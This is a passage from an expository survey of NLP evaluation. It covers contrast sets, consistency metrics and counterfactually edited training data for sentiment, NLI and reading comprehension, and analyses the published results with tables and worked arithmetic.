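| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

Gardner and colleagues conclude that people do about equally well on the original and edited versions. This is fair for three of the datasets, but on Quoref, people's scores fell by 6.8 points, nearly half as much as the model's. Some of Quoref's edits put more text between a name and its pronoun, or replaced a familiar name with a rarer one, and either could slow people down too. With so few questions, part of the drop may also be due to chance.

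They did not run this check on BoolQ, or on DROP and MC-TACO, where the models' scores fell the most, by 25.7 and 24 points. Part of those two declines could therefore come from added difficulty that nobody has measured.

### What consistency adds to accuracy

Consistency measures something that the two accuracy scores leave open, namely whether a model's mistakes on the originals and on the edits fall in the same sets. Suppose each set has one pivot and one edit. Let a be the accuracy on the pivots, b the accuracy on the edits, and c the consistency. Then

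a + b − 1 ≤ c ≤ min(a, b)

Consistency reaches the upper limit if the mistakes overlap as much as possible, and the lower limit if they never overlap.

On IMDb film reviews, Gardner and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the originals and 84.2% on the edits. Its consistency should therefore be between 78.0% and 84.2%, but they report 77.8%, and rounding does not quite explain the difference. The originals were 488 test reviews that Kaushik and colleagues had also used, but Gardner and colleagues never state that the 93.8% was measured on exactly those reviews. It may come from a slightly different set.

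BERT almost never got both versions of a review wrong, but in about 22% of the pairs it got exactly one right. Each edit turns praise into complaint or complaint into praise, which reverses the correct label. Since there are only two labels, BERT must have given both versions the same label in those pairs.

The lack of overlap is unsurprising, since independent mistakes would coincide in only about five of the 488 pairs. Sentence parsing is a clearer case. The "with" phrase belongs to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser attached the phrase correctly in 64.7% of the originals and 46.0% of the edits. If its mistakes were independent, it would have got both right in about 30% of the pairs, but it did so in only 17.3%.

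These numbers imply that the parser got exactly one version right in about 76% of the 150 pairs. Since each sentence has only two reasonable attachments, it must usually have chosen the same one both times. Gardner and colleagues infer that the parser has a fixed preference between words like "demanded" and "talks", regardless of what follows "with". An ordinary test set would probably not reveal this, because the same three words rarely occur together twice.

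A model that ignores the edited part of every pair gets 50% accuracy on two-label data and 0% consistency. One that guesses at random also gets 50% accuracy, but 25% consistency. A model can therefore score below chance on consistency even when its accuracy is at chance.

### Adversarial examples test the opposite failure

Adversarial examples are also small edits of test examples, but they leave the correct answer unchanged. Jia and Liang, for example, added distractor sentences to SQuAD paragraphs. A model fails on an adversarial example if the edit changes its answer, whereas it fails on most contrast-set edits if its answer stays the same. The same model can be misled by an irrelevant sentence about a town hall and also ignore the difference between "burn down" and "open".

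A tester who edits text automatically has to check that the correct answer stayed the same. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) examined five programs that change words or letters until a model's prediction changes. GPT-4 judged the edited NLI pairs from MultiNLI, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%. For three of the programs, about 40% of the edits had changed the correct label, and for a fourth the share was higher. In many apparent failures, therefore, the model was right to change its answer. Experts avoid this problem in contrast sets by writing the new label along with the edit.

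### Rule-based contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could write label-changing edits, because it would normally have to be able to do the task in order to know the new label. NLI allows some exceptions. Li, Shengshuo and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistically-Informed Transformations (LIT)*, wrote grammatical rules whose effect on the label they could predict. Their system works in five steps:

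1. A parser with a large hand-written grammar of English turns the sentence into a description of its structure and meaning.
2. A rule changes one feature of that description, such as the tense.
3. The grammar generates sentences that match the new description. It rejects nearly all ungrammatical ones, such as "Alice may will see Bob".
4. GPT-2, a language model, picks the sentence it finds most probable.
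5. Another rule assigns the label. If "may" is added to the premise, for example, an entailment or a contradiction becomes neutral, because what may be true settles nothing.

The system could transform both sentences in only about a fifth of the pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI, and long or complicated sentences are the most likely to be missing. But it needs no human editors, and it can combine several changes in one sentence.

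Li and colleagues tested the large version of RoBERTa on the transformed MultiNLI pairs before and after adding transformed pairs to its training data. The table gives accuracy in percent. The row for tenses has two figures because either sentence can be the one in the future tense.

| Change | Label | Originals | Transformed | Transformed, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sentences rewritten as "It is Alice who ..." | Same | 91.9 | 85.2 | 89.8 |
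| Both sentences in the passive | Same | 95.3 | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| "May" added to the premise | Neutral | 90.9 | 15.1 | 99.1 |
| One sentence in the future tense, the other in the past | Neutral | 93.2 and 91.6 | 5.4 and 42.0 | 99.1 and 99.6 |

RoBERTa performed well on changes that keep the label but poorly on those that change it. When the correct label became neutral, it usually predicted another label. It had few relevant examples to learn from in MultiNLI, where fewer than 1% of the sentences that the system could parse contained "may".

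The assigned labels are not very reliable, though. Three experts checked 100 transformed pairs and agreed with 92% of the labels for label-preserving changes but only 76% of those for label-changing ones. For example, "Alice died" still contradicts "Alice will be eating", despite the difference in tense. A careful reader would therefore score only about 76% on the label-changing pairs. RoBERTa's scores of 5% and 15% are too far below that for wrong labels to explain. Its 99% after extra training is higher than a careful reader's score, which suggests that the model learned the labelling rule, including its mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have memorised a trick, such as answering "neutral" whenever the tenses differ.

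They also use "consistency" differently from Gardner and colleagues, calling a model consistent if it gives the same prediction before and after a change, whether or not the prediction is right. This makes sense for a change from active to passive voice, but a model shouldn't give the same answer when the correct label has changed.

### Why a high score is not proof

Failing a contrast set shows that a model gets the task wrong near the original example. A model can also pass and still be wrong there, because the set contains only the few edits someone wrote. Gardner and colleagues therefore treat consistency as an upper limit on how closely a model follows the correct boundary. In the library example, a model that relies on matching verbs passes until somebody thinks of adding a second fire. Experts can overlook a shortcut like this as easily as the writers of challenge sets can.

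Training on the same kinds of edits makes a pass even less informative. Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro (2024), in *Investigating a Benchmark for Training-set free Evaluation of Linguistic Capabilities*, demonstrated this with passages about football matches. They generated pairs in which one small addition changes the answer, as when "She scored a goal from 25 metres away" becomes "She almost scored a goal from 25 metres away". They counted only the pairs whose unedited version a model answered correctly:

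score = pairs with both versions right / pairs with the unedited version right

This variant of consistency leaves out pairs that a model fails only because it wasn't trained on football reports. A RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD scored 11%. In a later experiment limited to adverbs like "almost", a model also trained on 1,000 examples from this generator scored 94%.

Schlegel and colleagues then moved "almost" to a position where it doesn't change the answer, as in "She scored a goal from almost 25 metres away", where the goal still counts. The trained model got 0.03% of these examples right. It had learned to ignore any sentence containing "almost", a shortcut created by the contrast examples. Only a set that includes some edits that keep the answer, like the reordered library passage, can expose this.

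Gardner and colleagues advised against training models on contrast sets, but their sets have been public since 2020, so a language model trained on web text may have seen them, along with the answers. A model that has memorised only the original benchmark is less of a problem, because it would tend to give the old answer to an edited question, which lowers its consistency.

### Newer models

Gupta and colleagues repeated the test on Gardner and colleagues' sets with Flan-T5-11B, a Google model whose instruction tuning had included training data for all of these tasks. Its consistency on ROPES, Quoref, MC-TACO and IMDb was much higher than in the 2020 results. Consistency did not show the same improvement on BoolQ and DROP, although the ordinary score rose on almost every dataset. It was still low on every dataset except IMDb. The newer models Llama-2 and Tülu-2 did worse on average.

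Asking Flan-T5 to explain its reasoning before answering did not raise its consistency on any dataset. Taking the most common answer from several explanations raised it on only two. Flan-T5 dates from 2022, so these results may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

IMDb's contrast set may now be too easy to reveal much. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned 19 models on ordinary training sets, and the best got 95.7% of the edited reviews right, slightly more than people did in the 2020 check. The best result on BoolQ's contrast set was 79.3%, about ten points below the same model's score on ordinary questions.

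Many recent consistency tests use edits that leave the correct answer unchanged. *CAT* (Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues, 2026) puts the options of each multiple-choice question in ten different orders. Under its strictest measure, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly every time. This resembles contrast consistency, but a model can easily pass by using a shortcut that doesn't depend on the order, such as picking the car engine because it is the odd one out among kitchen objects.

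*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a contrast set. It groups each logic question with reworded versions that use, for example, a double negation, a flipped negation or the passive voice. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent on only 60.3% of the groups. With reasoning on, its consistency rose to 85.4%. GPT-5.4 had the same accuracy and was consistent on 86.6% of the groups, and reasoning did not improve its results overall. The smaller reasoning model o4-mini was the most consistent, at 96.9%.

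The passive voice was the easiest change for most models, so rewording alone does not explain the gap. Questions on quantifiers such as "all" and "some" account for much of the remaining gap. Without them, GPT-5.4 with reasoning reached 97.7% consistency. These are rule-like changes to logic questions rather than experts' edits of a reading benchmark, so we can infer little from the results about how the same models would do on DROP or Quoref. The results show that even in 2026, a model with near-perfect accuracy can still give many inconsistent answers.

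In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) built 163 pairs to test the detection of misogyny in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. A strong model made no mistakes on this set. In one pair, the first sentence reports that a woman was called a slur, and the second states that calling a woman that slur is wrong. Only the first counts as misogynistic, but both contain the slur, so a program that just looks for the slur must get one of them wrong.

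The best of five simple classifiers labelled 85% of all the items correctly but got only 71% of the pairs right. Another classifier's accuracy was within about two percentage points of the best, but it got only 59% of the pairs right. An unnamed frontier language model got everything right.

There are several reasons to be cautious about that perfect score. The model had helped write the test and knew its design, although the researchers withheld the labels while it answered. All 416 items came from 40 sentence templates and had none of the spelling mistakes or slang of real comments. Yadav and Bhardwaj call the result an optimistic ceiling. They also treat the model's agreement with every label as independent confirmation that the labels are right, but it can't be fully independent because the model knew how the test worked. They supply a program for testing other language models but have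 not run it. They predict that, on noisier text and with simpler prompts, accuracy will hold up but consistency will fall.

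## Counterfactually edited training data written by people

Kaushik and colleagues added slightly edited examples to the training data of film-review and NLI classifiers the year before contrast sets used the same kind of edit to test models. If a training set contains both a review and a copy with a few words changed and the opposite label, a model can't fit both using only the words they share.

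### How the editors worked

Kaushik and colleagues recruited editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks. They accepted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks, with more than 97% of their work approved. Each editor saw a text and a new label, and had to make a few changes so that the text stayed coherent and the new label described it accurately, without changing anything unnecessarily. Ideally, an edit changes only what makes the label correct, which follows from the causal definition of "spurious".

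For sentiment, the researchers left out the longest fifth of IMDb's training reviews and sampled 2,500 of the rest, half of them favourable. Two workers revised each review. Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2%, as spam or because the opinion had not changed. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision. For each of the other 2,440, the researchers chose one revision at random. This gave 1,707 pairs of reviews for training, 245 for development and 488 for testing.

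Some edits were very small. One review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and 3 to 8. Another review said that the world of Atlantis "is fantastic", which became "is supposed to be fantastic". Other editors put quotation marks around words of praise to make them sarcastic.

Two editors of the same review usually changed different words. On average, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them changed. The overlap was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. A reviewer often expresses an opinion in several places, and an editor may reverse the review's sentiment without changing every one.

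The NLI data started from 2,500 SNLI pairs. Workers revised the hypothesis and left the premise alone in one task, and did the opposite in another. Each time, they wrote a version for both of the labels that the pair did not already have, so every original pair led to four new ones. Here is one edit of each kind:

| Sentence edited | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Students are inside of a lecture hall." | "Students are indoors." | Entailment |
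| Hypothesis | Same | "Students are on the soccer field." | Contradiction |
| None | "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair." | "There is an elderly woman in a crowd." | Entailment |
| Premise | "An elderly person in a crowd pushing a wheelchair." | Same | Neutral |

Three other workers then checked the label of every new pair, and the researchers decided the label when the workers disagreed. An original pair stayed in the dataset only if it had valid edits of both sentences for both new labels, and about 9% of the data failed this condition. *PairCFR* (2024), a later paper that trains on the same data, counts 2,266 original pairs and 9,064 edited ones.

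In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence. They earned $0.65 per revision and $0.15 per check. The whole project cost $10,778.14, or about 94 cents for each of the 11,504 edited examples in the finished datasets. Programs write edits more cheaply, but *People Make Better Edits* (2023) reports that for training models to detect sexism and hate speech, human edits worked better than edits by ChatGPT and two other systems.

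### Accuracy on original and revised reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on the reviews. The table shows the results for BERT and for a support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler classifier that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a review. "Original" and "revised" are the two versions of the 488 test reviews.

| Training reviews | SVM, original | SVM, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
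|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,700 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The SVM trained on the original reviews did no better than chance on the revised ones. A classifier that used only the words the editors had left alone would get exactly one version of each review right, so its two accuracies would add up to 100%. The SVM's accuracies add up to 131%, so it had learned some of the words that matter along with many that don't. BERT's add up to almost 170%. The researchers suggest that BERT may have benefited from pretraining on a larger body of text, where the spurious patterns in film reviews may not hold.

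The fair test of the edits compares training on the 3,400 mixed reviews with training on the 3,400 originals. Training on the mixed reviews made the SVM 33 points more accurate on revised reviews and 1.4 points less accurate on originals. BERT was 9 points more accurate on revised reviews and 1.7 points less accurate on originals. Kaushik and colleagues describe the loss on the originals as a possible tradeoff for breaking the reliance on spurious associations. If this tradeoff exists, it is small. BERT's 1.7-point loss amounts to about eight reviews, which could easily be chance, and the other three classifiers were between 1.1 and 3.7 points more accurate on the originals when trained on the mixed reviews.

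The gain on revised reviews is harder to interpret because the same group of editors revised both the training and the test reviews. An SVM trained and tested on revised reviews scored 91.2%, while one trained and tested on the same number of originals scored 80.0%. The revised reviews are evidently easier to classify by counting words. When editors made a review favourable, the words they inserted most often included "great", "good", "best" and "amazing", so part of the gain may come from learning what editors tend to write.

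*iFlip* (2026) repeats the experiment. A classifier trained only on original reviews correctly classified 77.9% of the original test reviews and 50.1% of the human-edited ones. Adding human-edited reviews to the training data raised these figures to 92.7% and 91.3%, but it also gave the second classifier more examples to learn from.

### Why "horror" loses its weight

In the original reviews, "romantic" signals praise and "horror" signals complaint. The SVM gave both words high weights when it trained on either the originals or the revisions alone, but they stopped being useful predictors when it trained on both.

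Suppose that 100 of the original reviews contain "horror", and that 70 of these are unfavourable. An editor who reverses the opinion has no reason to remove the film's genre, so the word stays in the revised review while the label changes:

| Reviews with "horror" | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 70 |
| Revised | 70 | 30 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

In the combined data, "horror" occurs equally often with each label. Its z-statistic, which compares a single word's split between the labels with an even one, falls from 4 to 0. The same happens to every word that the editors leave alone, whether or not anyone suspected a spurious association. "Great" keeps its association with praise because an editor who turns praise into complaint will usually remove the word, so it rarely appears in the unfavourable copy.

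The cancellation is complete only if every original has an edited copy. In the last row of the results table, only about one original in eleven has one. The 100 reviews with "horror" would gain about nine copies, and the unfavourable share would fall only from 70% to 67%. This fits the SVM's score of 76.2% on revised reviews after training on this large set, well below the 87.3% it reached with the small balanced one. BERT scored 93.9%, almost as high as with the balanced set, so it needed far fewer edited examples. Similarly, Tu and colleagues found that pretrained models tested on HANS had learned from a few hundred counterexamples in MultiNLI.

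People sometimes do edit these seemingly irrelevant words, although Kaushik and colleagues write that they never do. Their paper lists "even" as a spurious sign of a negative review, but its tables also include "even" among the words that editors most often inserted and removed. The paper lists "minutes" as spurious too, yet one editor made a positive review negative by adding that there was hardly any reason to keep watching past ten minutes. The labels may not balance exactly for such words.

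The mechanism also depends on which features the editors change. If they change only some of the features that matter, a model can learn to rely on those alone. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) argues this using the example of editors who always insert a negation.

Kaushik and colleagues tested how well the unedited words predict the label. They cut the edited passages out of the original training reviews, trained classifiers on what remained and tested them on complete reviews. The SVM got 57.8% right, and two of the other classifiers got 59.1% and 60.2%, so the remaining text predicted the label to some extent even though it was compatible with either opinion. BERT got 49.2%, no better than guessing. The simpler classifiers may have learned partly from words that express real opinion, since one editor's changes rarely covered every word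 that another editor would have changed.

### Amazon, Twitter and Yelp

Tests on other kinds of text avoid the problem of the editors' habits, because the editors didn't change those texts. Kaushik and colleagues used Yelp reviews, Twitter posts, and Amazon reviews of beauty products, fashion, appliances, gift cards, magazines and software. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy after training on 3,400 original film reviews, then the accuracy after training on the 3,400 mixed ones. Naïve Bayes is another word-counting method. ELMo and the Bi-LSTM are older types of neural network than BERT.

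| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.7 → 77.1 | 61.2 → 66.5 | 81.8 → 87.6 |
| Naïve Bayes | 66.9 → 82.6 | 64.6 → 73.9 | 77.5 → 89.6 |
| ELMo | 79.1 → 78.4 | 69.5 → 70.0 | 82.0 → 87.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | 65.9 → 82.7 | 55.3 → 68.7 | 78.0 → 86.2 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 85.1 | 79.3 → 82.9 | 85.3 → 89.4 |

The mixed training data gave the better result in 14 of the 15 comparisons, although it contained only half as many independent reviews. This is the paper's best evidence that models learn something general about sentiment from the edits. The gains for BERT are modest, between 3.6 and 5.1 points, and come from comparing training sets of equal size. Thousands of unedited IMDb reviews were already available at no extra cost, and the paper doesn't report how a model trained on all 19,000 would do on Amazon, Twitter or Yelp.

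A model could also learn to recognise the edits. It might then treat "horror" as a bad sign in ordinary reviews and a good sign in edited ones, doing well on both without dropping the association. To test whether this was possible, the researchers trained classifiers to tell original from revised text. On the film reviews, where guessing gives 50% accuracy, BERT reached 77.3%. On NLI, where always answering "revised" gives 66.7%, BERT reached 64.8% on pairs with revised premises and 69.7% on those with revised hypotheses.

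The edits to NLI pairs are almost undetectable, but many edited reviews are recognisable, so a model could have used a separate rule for them. The results on other text make this less likely to be the main explanation. Yelp contains only ordinary reviews, so a model that kept its old rule for ordinary reviews would have had no advantage there.

### Revised premises and hypotheses

BERT handled the edits less well on NLI than on film reviews. The table gives its accuracy on original SNLI pairs and on the two kinds of edited pair. Always guessing the same label gets about 35% on each.

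| Training pairs | SNLI | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 3,300 with revised premises | 50.6 | 66.3 | 50.1 |
| 3,300 with revised hypotheses | 71.9 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| 8,300: originals and both kinds of edit | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 8,300 originals | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 500,000 originals | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

After training on half a million original pairs, BERT scored 90.4% on SNLI but only 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise. Training on the mixed set of 8,300 pairs, a sixtieth of the data, raised the score on revised premises to 64.6%. On revised hypotheses, training on the half-million originals worked better. Edited premises therefore taught BERT something that more SNLI data didn't, but edited hypotheses added little. With equal amounts of training data, the loss on ordinary SNLI pairs was 4.3 points, larger than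 the loss on film reviews.

Some revised premises are also odd sentences of a kind rare in photo captions, which may explain some of BERT's difficulty with them. One premise describes an exhausted woman cycling in a competition, and the hypothesis is "A tall person on a bike". To make the hypothesis follow, the editor added that the competition was for people over seven feet tall.

Premise edits matter because they leave the hypothesis unchanged while the label changes, so a model can't get these pairs right by reading the hypothesis alone. Kaushik and colleagues checked this with a Bi-LSTM that sees only the hypothesis:

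| Training pairs | SNLI | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 originals | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |
| 8,300 originals | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 |
| 8,300: originals and both kinds of edit | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
| 6,600 edited pairs only | 32.4 | 35.1 | 33.4 |

The 15.4% in the first row is far below chance, and simple arithmetic predicts it. Each hypothesis occurs in the test with two revised premises, one for each label that the original pair did not have. If the model labels the original pair correctly, which happens 69% of the time, the same answer is wrong for both revised pairs. If it gets the original wrong, its answer is right for one of the two. The expected accuracy is therefore

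0.69 × 0 + 0.31 × 1/2 ≈ 15.5%

Training on the mixed data lowered accuracy on the original pairs from 69.0% to 44.0%. Some of this drop is due to the smaller training set. With training sets of equal size, accuracy fell from 60.2% to 44.0%.

The model was still about nine points better than a constant guess, so the mixed data must still contain a cue. Kaushik and colleagues trace it mainly to the original pairs, because accuracy fell to 32.4% when they left those out. But the dataset's design suggests that the cue is in the edited hypotheses, which each occur once, with one label. Each original hypothesis occurs three times in the mixed data, once with every label, so on its own it can't teach the model anything. The editors also shared some habits with SNLI's first writers. "No" was among the ten words they inserted most often when they turned a hypothesis into a contradiction. Leaving out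 the original pairs would lower the score anyway, because each original hypothesis would then occur only with the two labels that are wrong for it in SNLI.

In *iFlip*, human edits of hypotheses raised accuracy on SNLI from 40.9% to 58.4%, but edits of premises raised it only to 42.3%. The starting score is so close to chance that the classifier can hardly have relied on SNLI's artifacts, or any other features, before the edits.

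### Edited questions for BoolQ

In *More Bang for Your Buck*, Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020) tried training reading comprehension models on edited data. They asked crowd workers to edit about 4,000 of BoolQ's yes/no questions so that the answers changed. Workers could add or remove up to four words in each question. For example, the answer to "Will there be a season 4 of da vinci's demons?" is no, but changing the question to whether there was a season 3 makes the answer yes.

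The researchers used a model to guide the writing, unlike Kaushik and colleagues. Workers edited each question until a RoBERTa model trained on BoolQ had low confidence in the correct answer, even if the model still answered correctly. Three other workers then answered every question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred", and the researchers dropped questions without a clear answer. These workers saw all the versions of a question together, so in a second round annotators answered each version separately to check that it could be answered on its own.

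The dataset has 17,323 questions in 4,064 groups, each with an original question and its edits. Some of the edited questions take careful thought. *Natural Perturbations for BoolQ*, the dataset's documentation, gives the example "is thanksgiving sometimes the last thursday of the month?" The passage puts the holiday on the fourth Thursday of November, and also mentions that Lincoln's 1863 proclamation set it on the last Thursday. The stored answer is yes, with an agreement score of 0.75.

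Khashabi and colleagues trained the large version of RoBERTa and tested it on four sets of questions: the ordinary BoolQ test, the test portion of their own edited data, the expert-written BoolQ contrast set by Gardner and colleagues, and 260 yes/no questions from MultiRC, a reading dataset from other sources.

| Training data | BoolQ | Crowd-edited questions | Expert contrast set | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
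| BoolQ | 86.1 | 68.7 | 71.1 | 70.3 |
| Edited groups | 78.6 | 78.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| Both | 85.5 | 81.1 | 76.4 | 78.8 |
| People | 89.0 | 89.4 | Not measured | About 83 |

Training on both datasets barely reduced performance on BoolQ and improved it on the other three tests. The combined training set is larger, so this result alone doesn't show that edited questions are better than new ones. Training on the edited groups without the original BoolQ data gave no advantage on the experts' edits. The 68.7% in the first row makes a model trained on BoolQ look weaker than it is, because the workers were trying to fool such a model when they wrote their questions.

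To compare edited questions with new ones fairly, the researchers worked out what each would cost. Let a new question cost 1 unit and an edit r units. If every group contains c questions, one new and the rest edited, then C groups cost

b = (1 + (c − 1)r) × C

With a budget of 1,500 units, a designer can buy 1,500 separate questions. For groups of four, the same budget buys more as edits get cheaper:

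| Cost of an edit (r) | Cost of a group of four | Groups | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 375 | 1,500 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | About 536 | About 2,140 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 750 | 3,000 |

Khashabi and colleagues kept the training set at about 3,700 questions and varied the maximum size of a group, meaning an original question and its edits, from one question to four. Accuracy on BoolQ, the contrast set and MultiRC stayed about the same. Edited questions were therefore about as useful for training as new ones, which helps when new questions are hard to get. When the researchers instead kept the number of groups at 1,000 and added edits to them, accuracy rose with every addition.

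For the same total cost, the edited groups did better whenever an edit cost at most 0.6 times as much as a new question. When an edit cost a third as much (r = 1/3), the researchers estimate the benefit at about 10% on the contrast set and 5% on MultiRC. The MultiRC figure is imprecise because 5% of 260 questions is only 13, even though they averaged each result over five random samples of the training data.

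The case for editing BoolQ therefore depends on how much an edit costs relative to a new question. The researchers paid $0.20 per edit, but the $0.60 for a new question is their guess at what a typical writing task costs. They did not know what BoolQ had cost. Google's users had typed its questions for free, so the expense was in finding passages and answers. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, assume that an edit takes a worker about as long as a new example. If so, the cost ratio r is close to 1 and editing loses its advantage.

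## When training on edited examples improves generalisation

When an edit costs as much as a new example, it is worth paying for only if a model learns more from it. A fair test is to train one model on edited examples and another on the same number of ordinary ones, then compare them on text from a different source. Models trained on edited examples have done well in this comparison on sentiment analysis, but not on NLI.

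### A linear model of editing

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, try to explain why edits helped on film reviews. They use a model with two features. In a review, x₁ might be the amount of praise and x₂ the amount of romance. Both depend on a hidden factor z, such as the kind of film, but only x₁ affects the label y:

x₁ = bz + u₁

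x₂ = cz + u₂

y = ax₁ + u₃

The u terms are independent random noise. With enough data, linear regression gives x₁ the weight a and x₂ the weight 0, so a model that measures praise without error does not rely on romance.

Now suppose the model sees only a blurred version of x₁, with extra noise of variance s. Romance then becomes useful, because it says something about the kind of film and so about the praise that the model couldn't measure. If a, b, c and all the other variances are 1, the weights are

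- praise: 3/(3 + 2s)
- romance: s/(3 + 2s)

At s = 1 the weights of praise and romance are 0.6 and 0.2, and at s = 3 both are a third. Adding noise to romance has the opposite effect. If s = 1 and the added noise has variance 3, the weight of romance falls from 0.2 to 0.07 and the weight of praise rises from 0.6 to 0.64.

Kaushik and colleagues argue that a neural network trained on limited data is in a similar position, because it represents the text imperfectly. An editor who changes the praise and leaves the romance alone removes the correlation between the two. Romance then carries no information about praise, so its weight is 0 even if the model's representation of praise is noisy.

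They also consider the reverse case, where the writer's opinion causes the words. The model then gives romance some weight even without blurring. Editing amounts to changing the opinion and asking a person to write the review that would have resulted, which again separates romance from the label. They admit that real text is much messier than either case.

### Replacing words with noise

The linear model predicts that if random words replace the ones an editor would change in the training reviews, a classifier should rely on the rest of each review and so do worse on other kinds of text. Replacing the other words instead should make it do better on other kinds of text, even if it does worse on film reviews.

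Kaushik and colleagues tested this on 1,700 original film reviews. The table gives accuracy with no noise, with all the edited words replaced, and with all the unedited words replaced.

| Test data | SVM, no noise | SVM, edited words replaced | SVM, unedited words replaced | BERT, no noise | BERT, edited words replaced | BERT, unedited words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
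| Amazon | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
| Twitter | 62.5 | 50.1 | 66.4 | 76.4 | 52.6 | 58.7 |
| Yelp | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |

The SVM behaved as predicted. It unsurprisingly did badly without the words that express the opinion. More tellingly, replacing everything else lowered its score by ten points on film reviews but raised it by between 1.5 and 3.9 points on the other three sources.

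BERT's accuracy fell by at least 13 points on every source when random words replaced the unedited words, which make up most of a review. Replacing only a tenth of the unedited words raised its accuracy on Amazon and Yelp by about two points, but the BERT run without noise may simply have been a weak one, since 10% noise also raised accuracy on revised reviews by 9 to 11 points, even when the noise replaced words that automatic methods had marked as important.

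Those automatic methods were attention and saliency scores, which estimate how much each word influences a model's answer. Replacing all the words selected using attention lowered the SVM's accuracy on Yelp by 4 points, compared with 28 for the editors' words. The editors were evidently better at finding words that matter in other kinds of review.

On NLI, only half of the prediction held. The researchers trained BERT on SNLI pairs in which people had highlighted the words that decided the label. Replacing the highlighted words in the training pairs lowered BERT's accuracy on one half of MultiNLI's development set from 75.6% to 53.3%, but replacing the other words also lowered it, to 70.8%. The two treatments did not replace equal amounts of text, because the researchers had kept only pairs with at least ten highlighted words, and many of these had more highlighted than unhighlighted words.

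### Equal-sized training sets on sentiment

Kaushik and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by rerunning the comparison between training on 3,400 original reviews and training on a mixture of 1,700 original and 1,700 edited ones. This time, each test set had equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable texts. Each cell gives the accuracy after training on the originals, then after training on the mixture.

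| Classifier | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 74.5 → 79.3 | 63.1 → 66.8 | 81.9 → 85.6 |
| Naïve Bayes | 74.3 → 78.6 | 63.7 → 72.4 | 82.3 → 86.3 |
| Bi-LSTM | 68.9 → 71.4 | 50.7 → 58.2 | 72.0 → 73.7 |
| BERT | 80.0 → 83.3 | 72.6 → 82.8 | 84.3 → 86.6 |

The mixture did better in all 12 comparisons. To see whether human editing mattered, the researchers also tried four programs that rewrite a review with the opposite sentiment. None did as well as the human edits on any test. The paper describes the programs' output as often better than an equal number of original reviews, but it was better in only 8 of the paper's 48 comparisons. An added copy therefore has to be a good edit as well as have the opposite label.

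Training on even good edits helps on new text only if the spurious associations don't hold there. Kaushik and colleagues point out that a link between genre and praise in book reviews might be useless for reviews of kitchen appliances but still hold for audiobooks. Unlearning the link would then not help a model on audiobook reviews.

### Edited SNLI pairs against new ones

Huang and colleagues ran the equal-size comparison on NLI. They trained RoBERTa on three kinds of training set:

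- the 8,300 pairs from the edited SNLI data, including the originals
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, in five different random samples
- only the 1,700 original pairs that the editors had started from

Twenty models with randomly chosen settings were trained on each training set and tested on MultiNLI, whose premises come from ten sources instead of photo captions. Models trained on the edited set did better than those trained on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than those trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs.

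Edited pairs repeat most of the wording of their originals, which may explain the differences in accuracy. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 21,500 in the originals alone and 60,200 in the ordinary sample. Editing therefore added variety, but less than new pairs would have. Three training sets are too few to establish that variety caused the differences in accuracy.

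MultiNLI is a weak test of whether a model has stopped relying on SNLI's artifacts. Its writers followed a procedure similar to SNLI's, and hypotheses with a negation are often contradictions there too, so a model that keeps this association can still benefit from it. Two models could therefore score equally on MultiNLI even if one relies less on artifacts.

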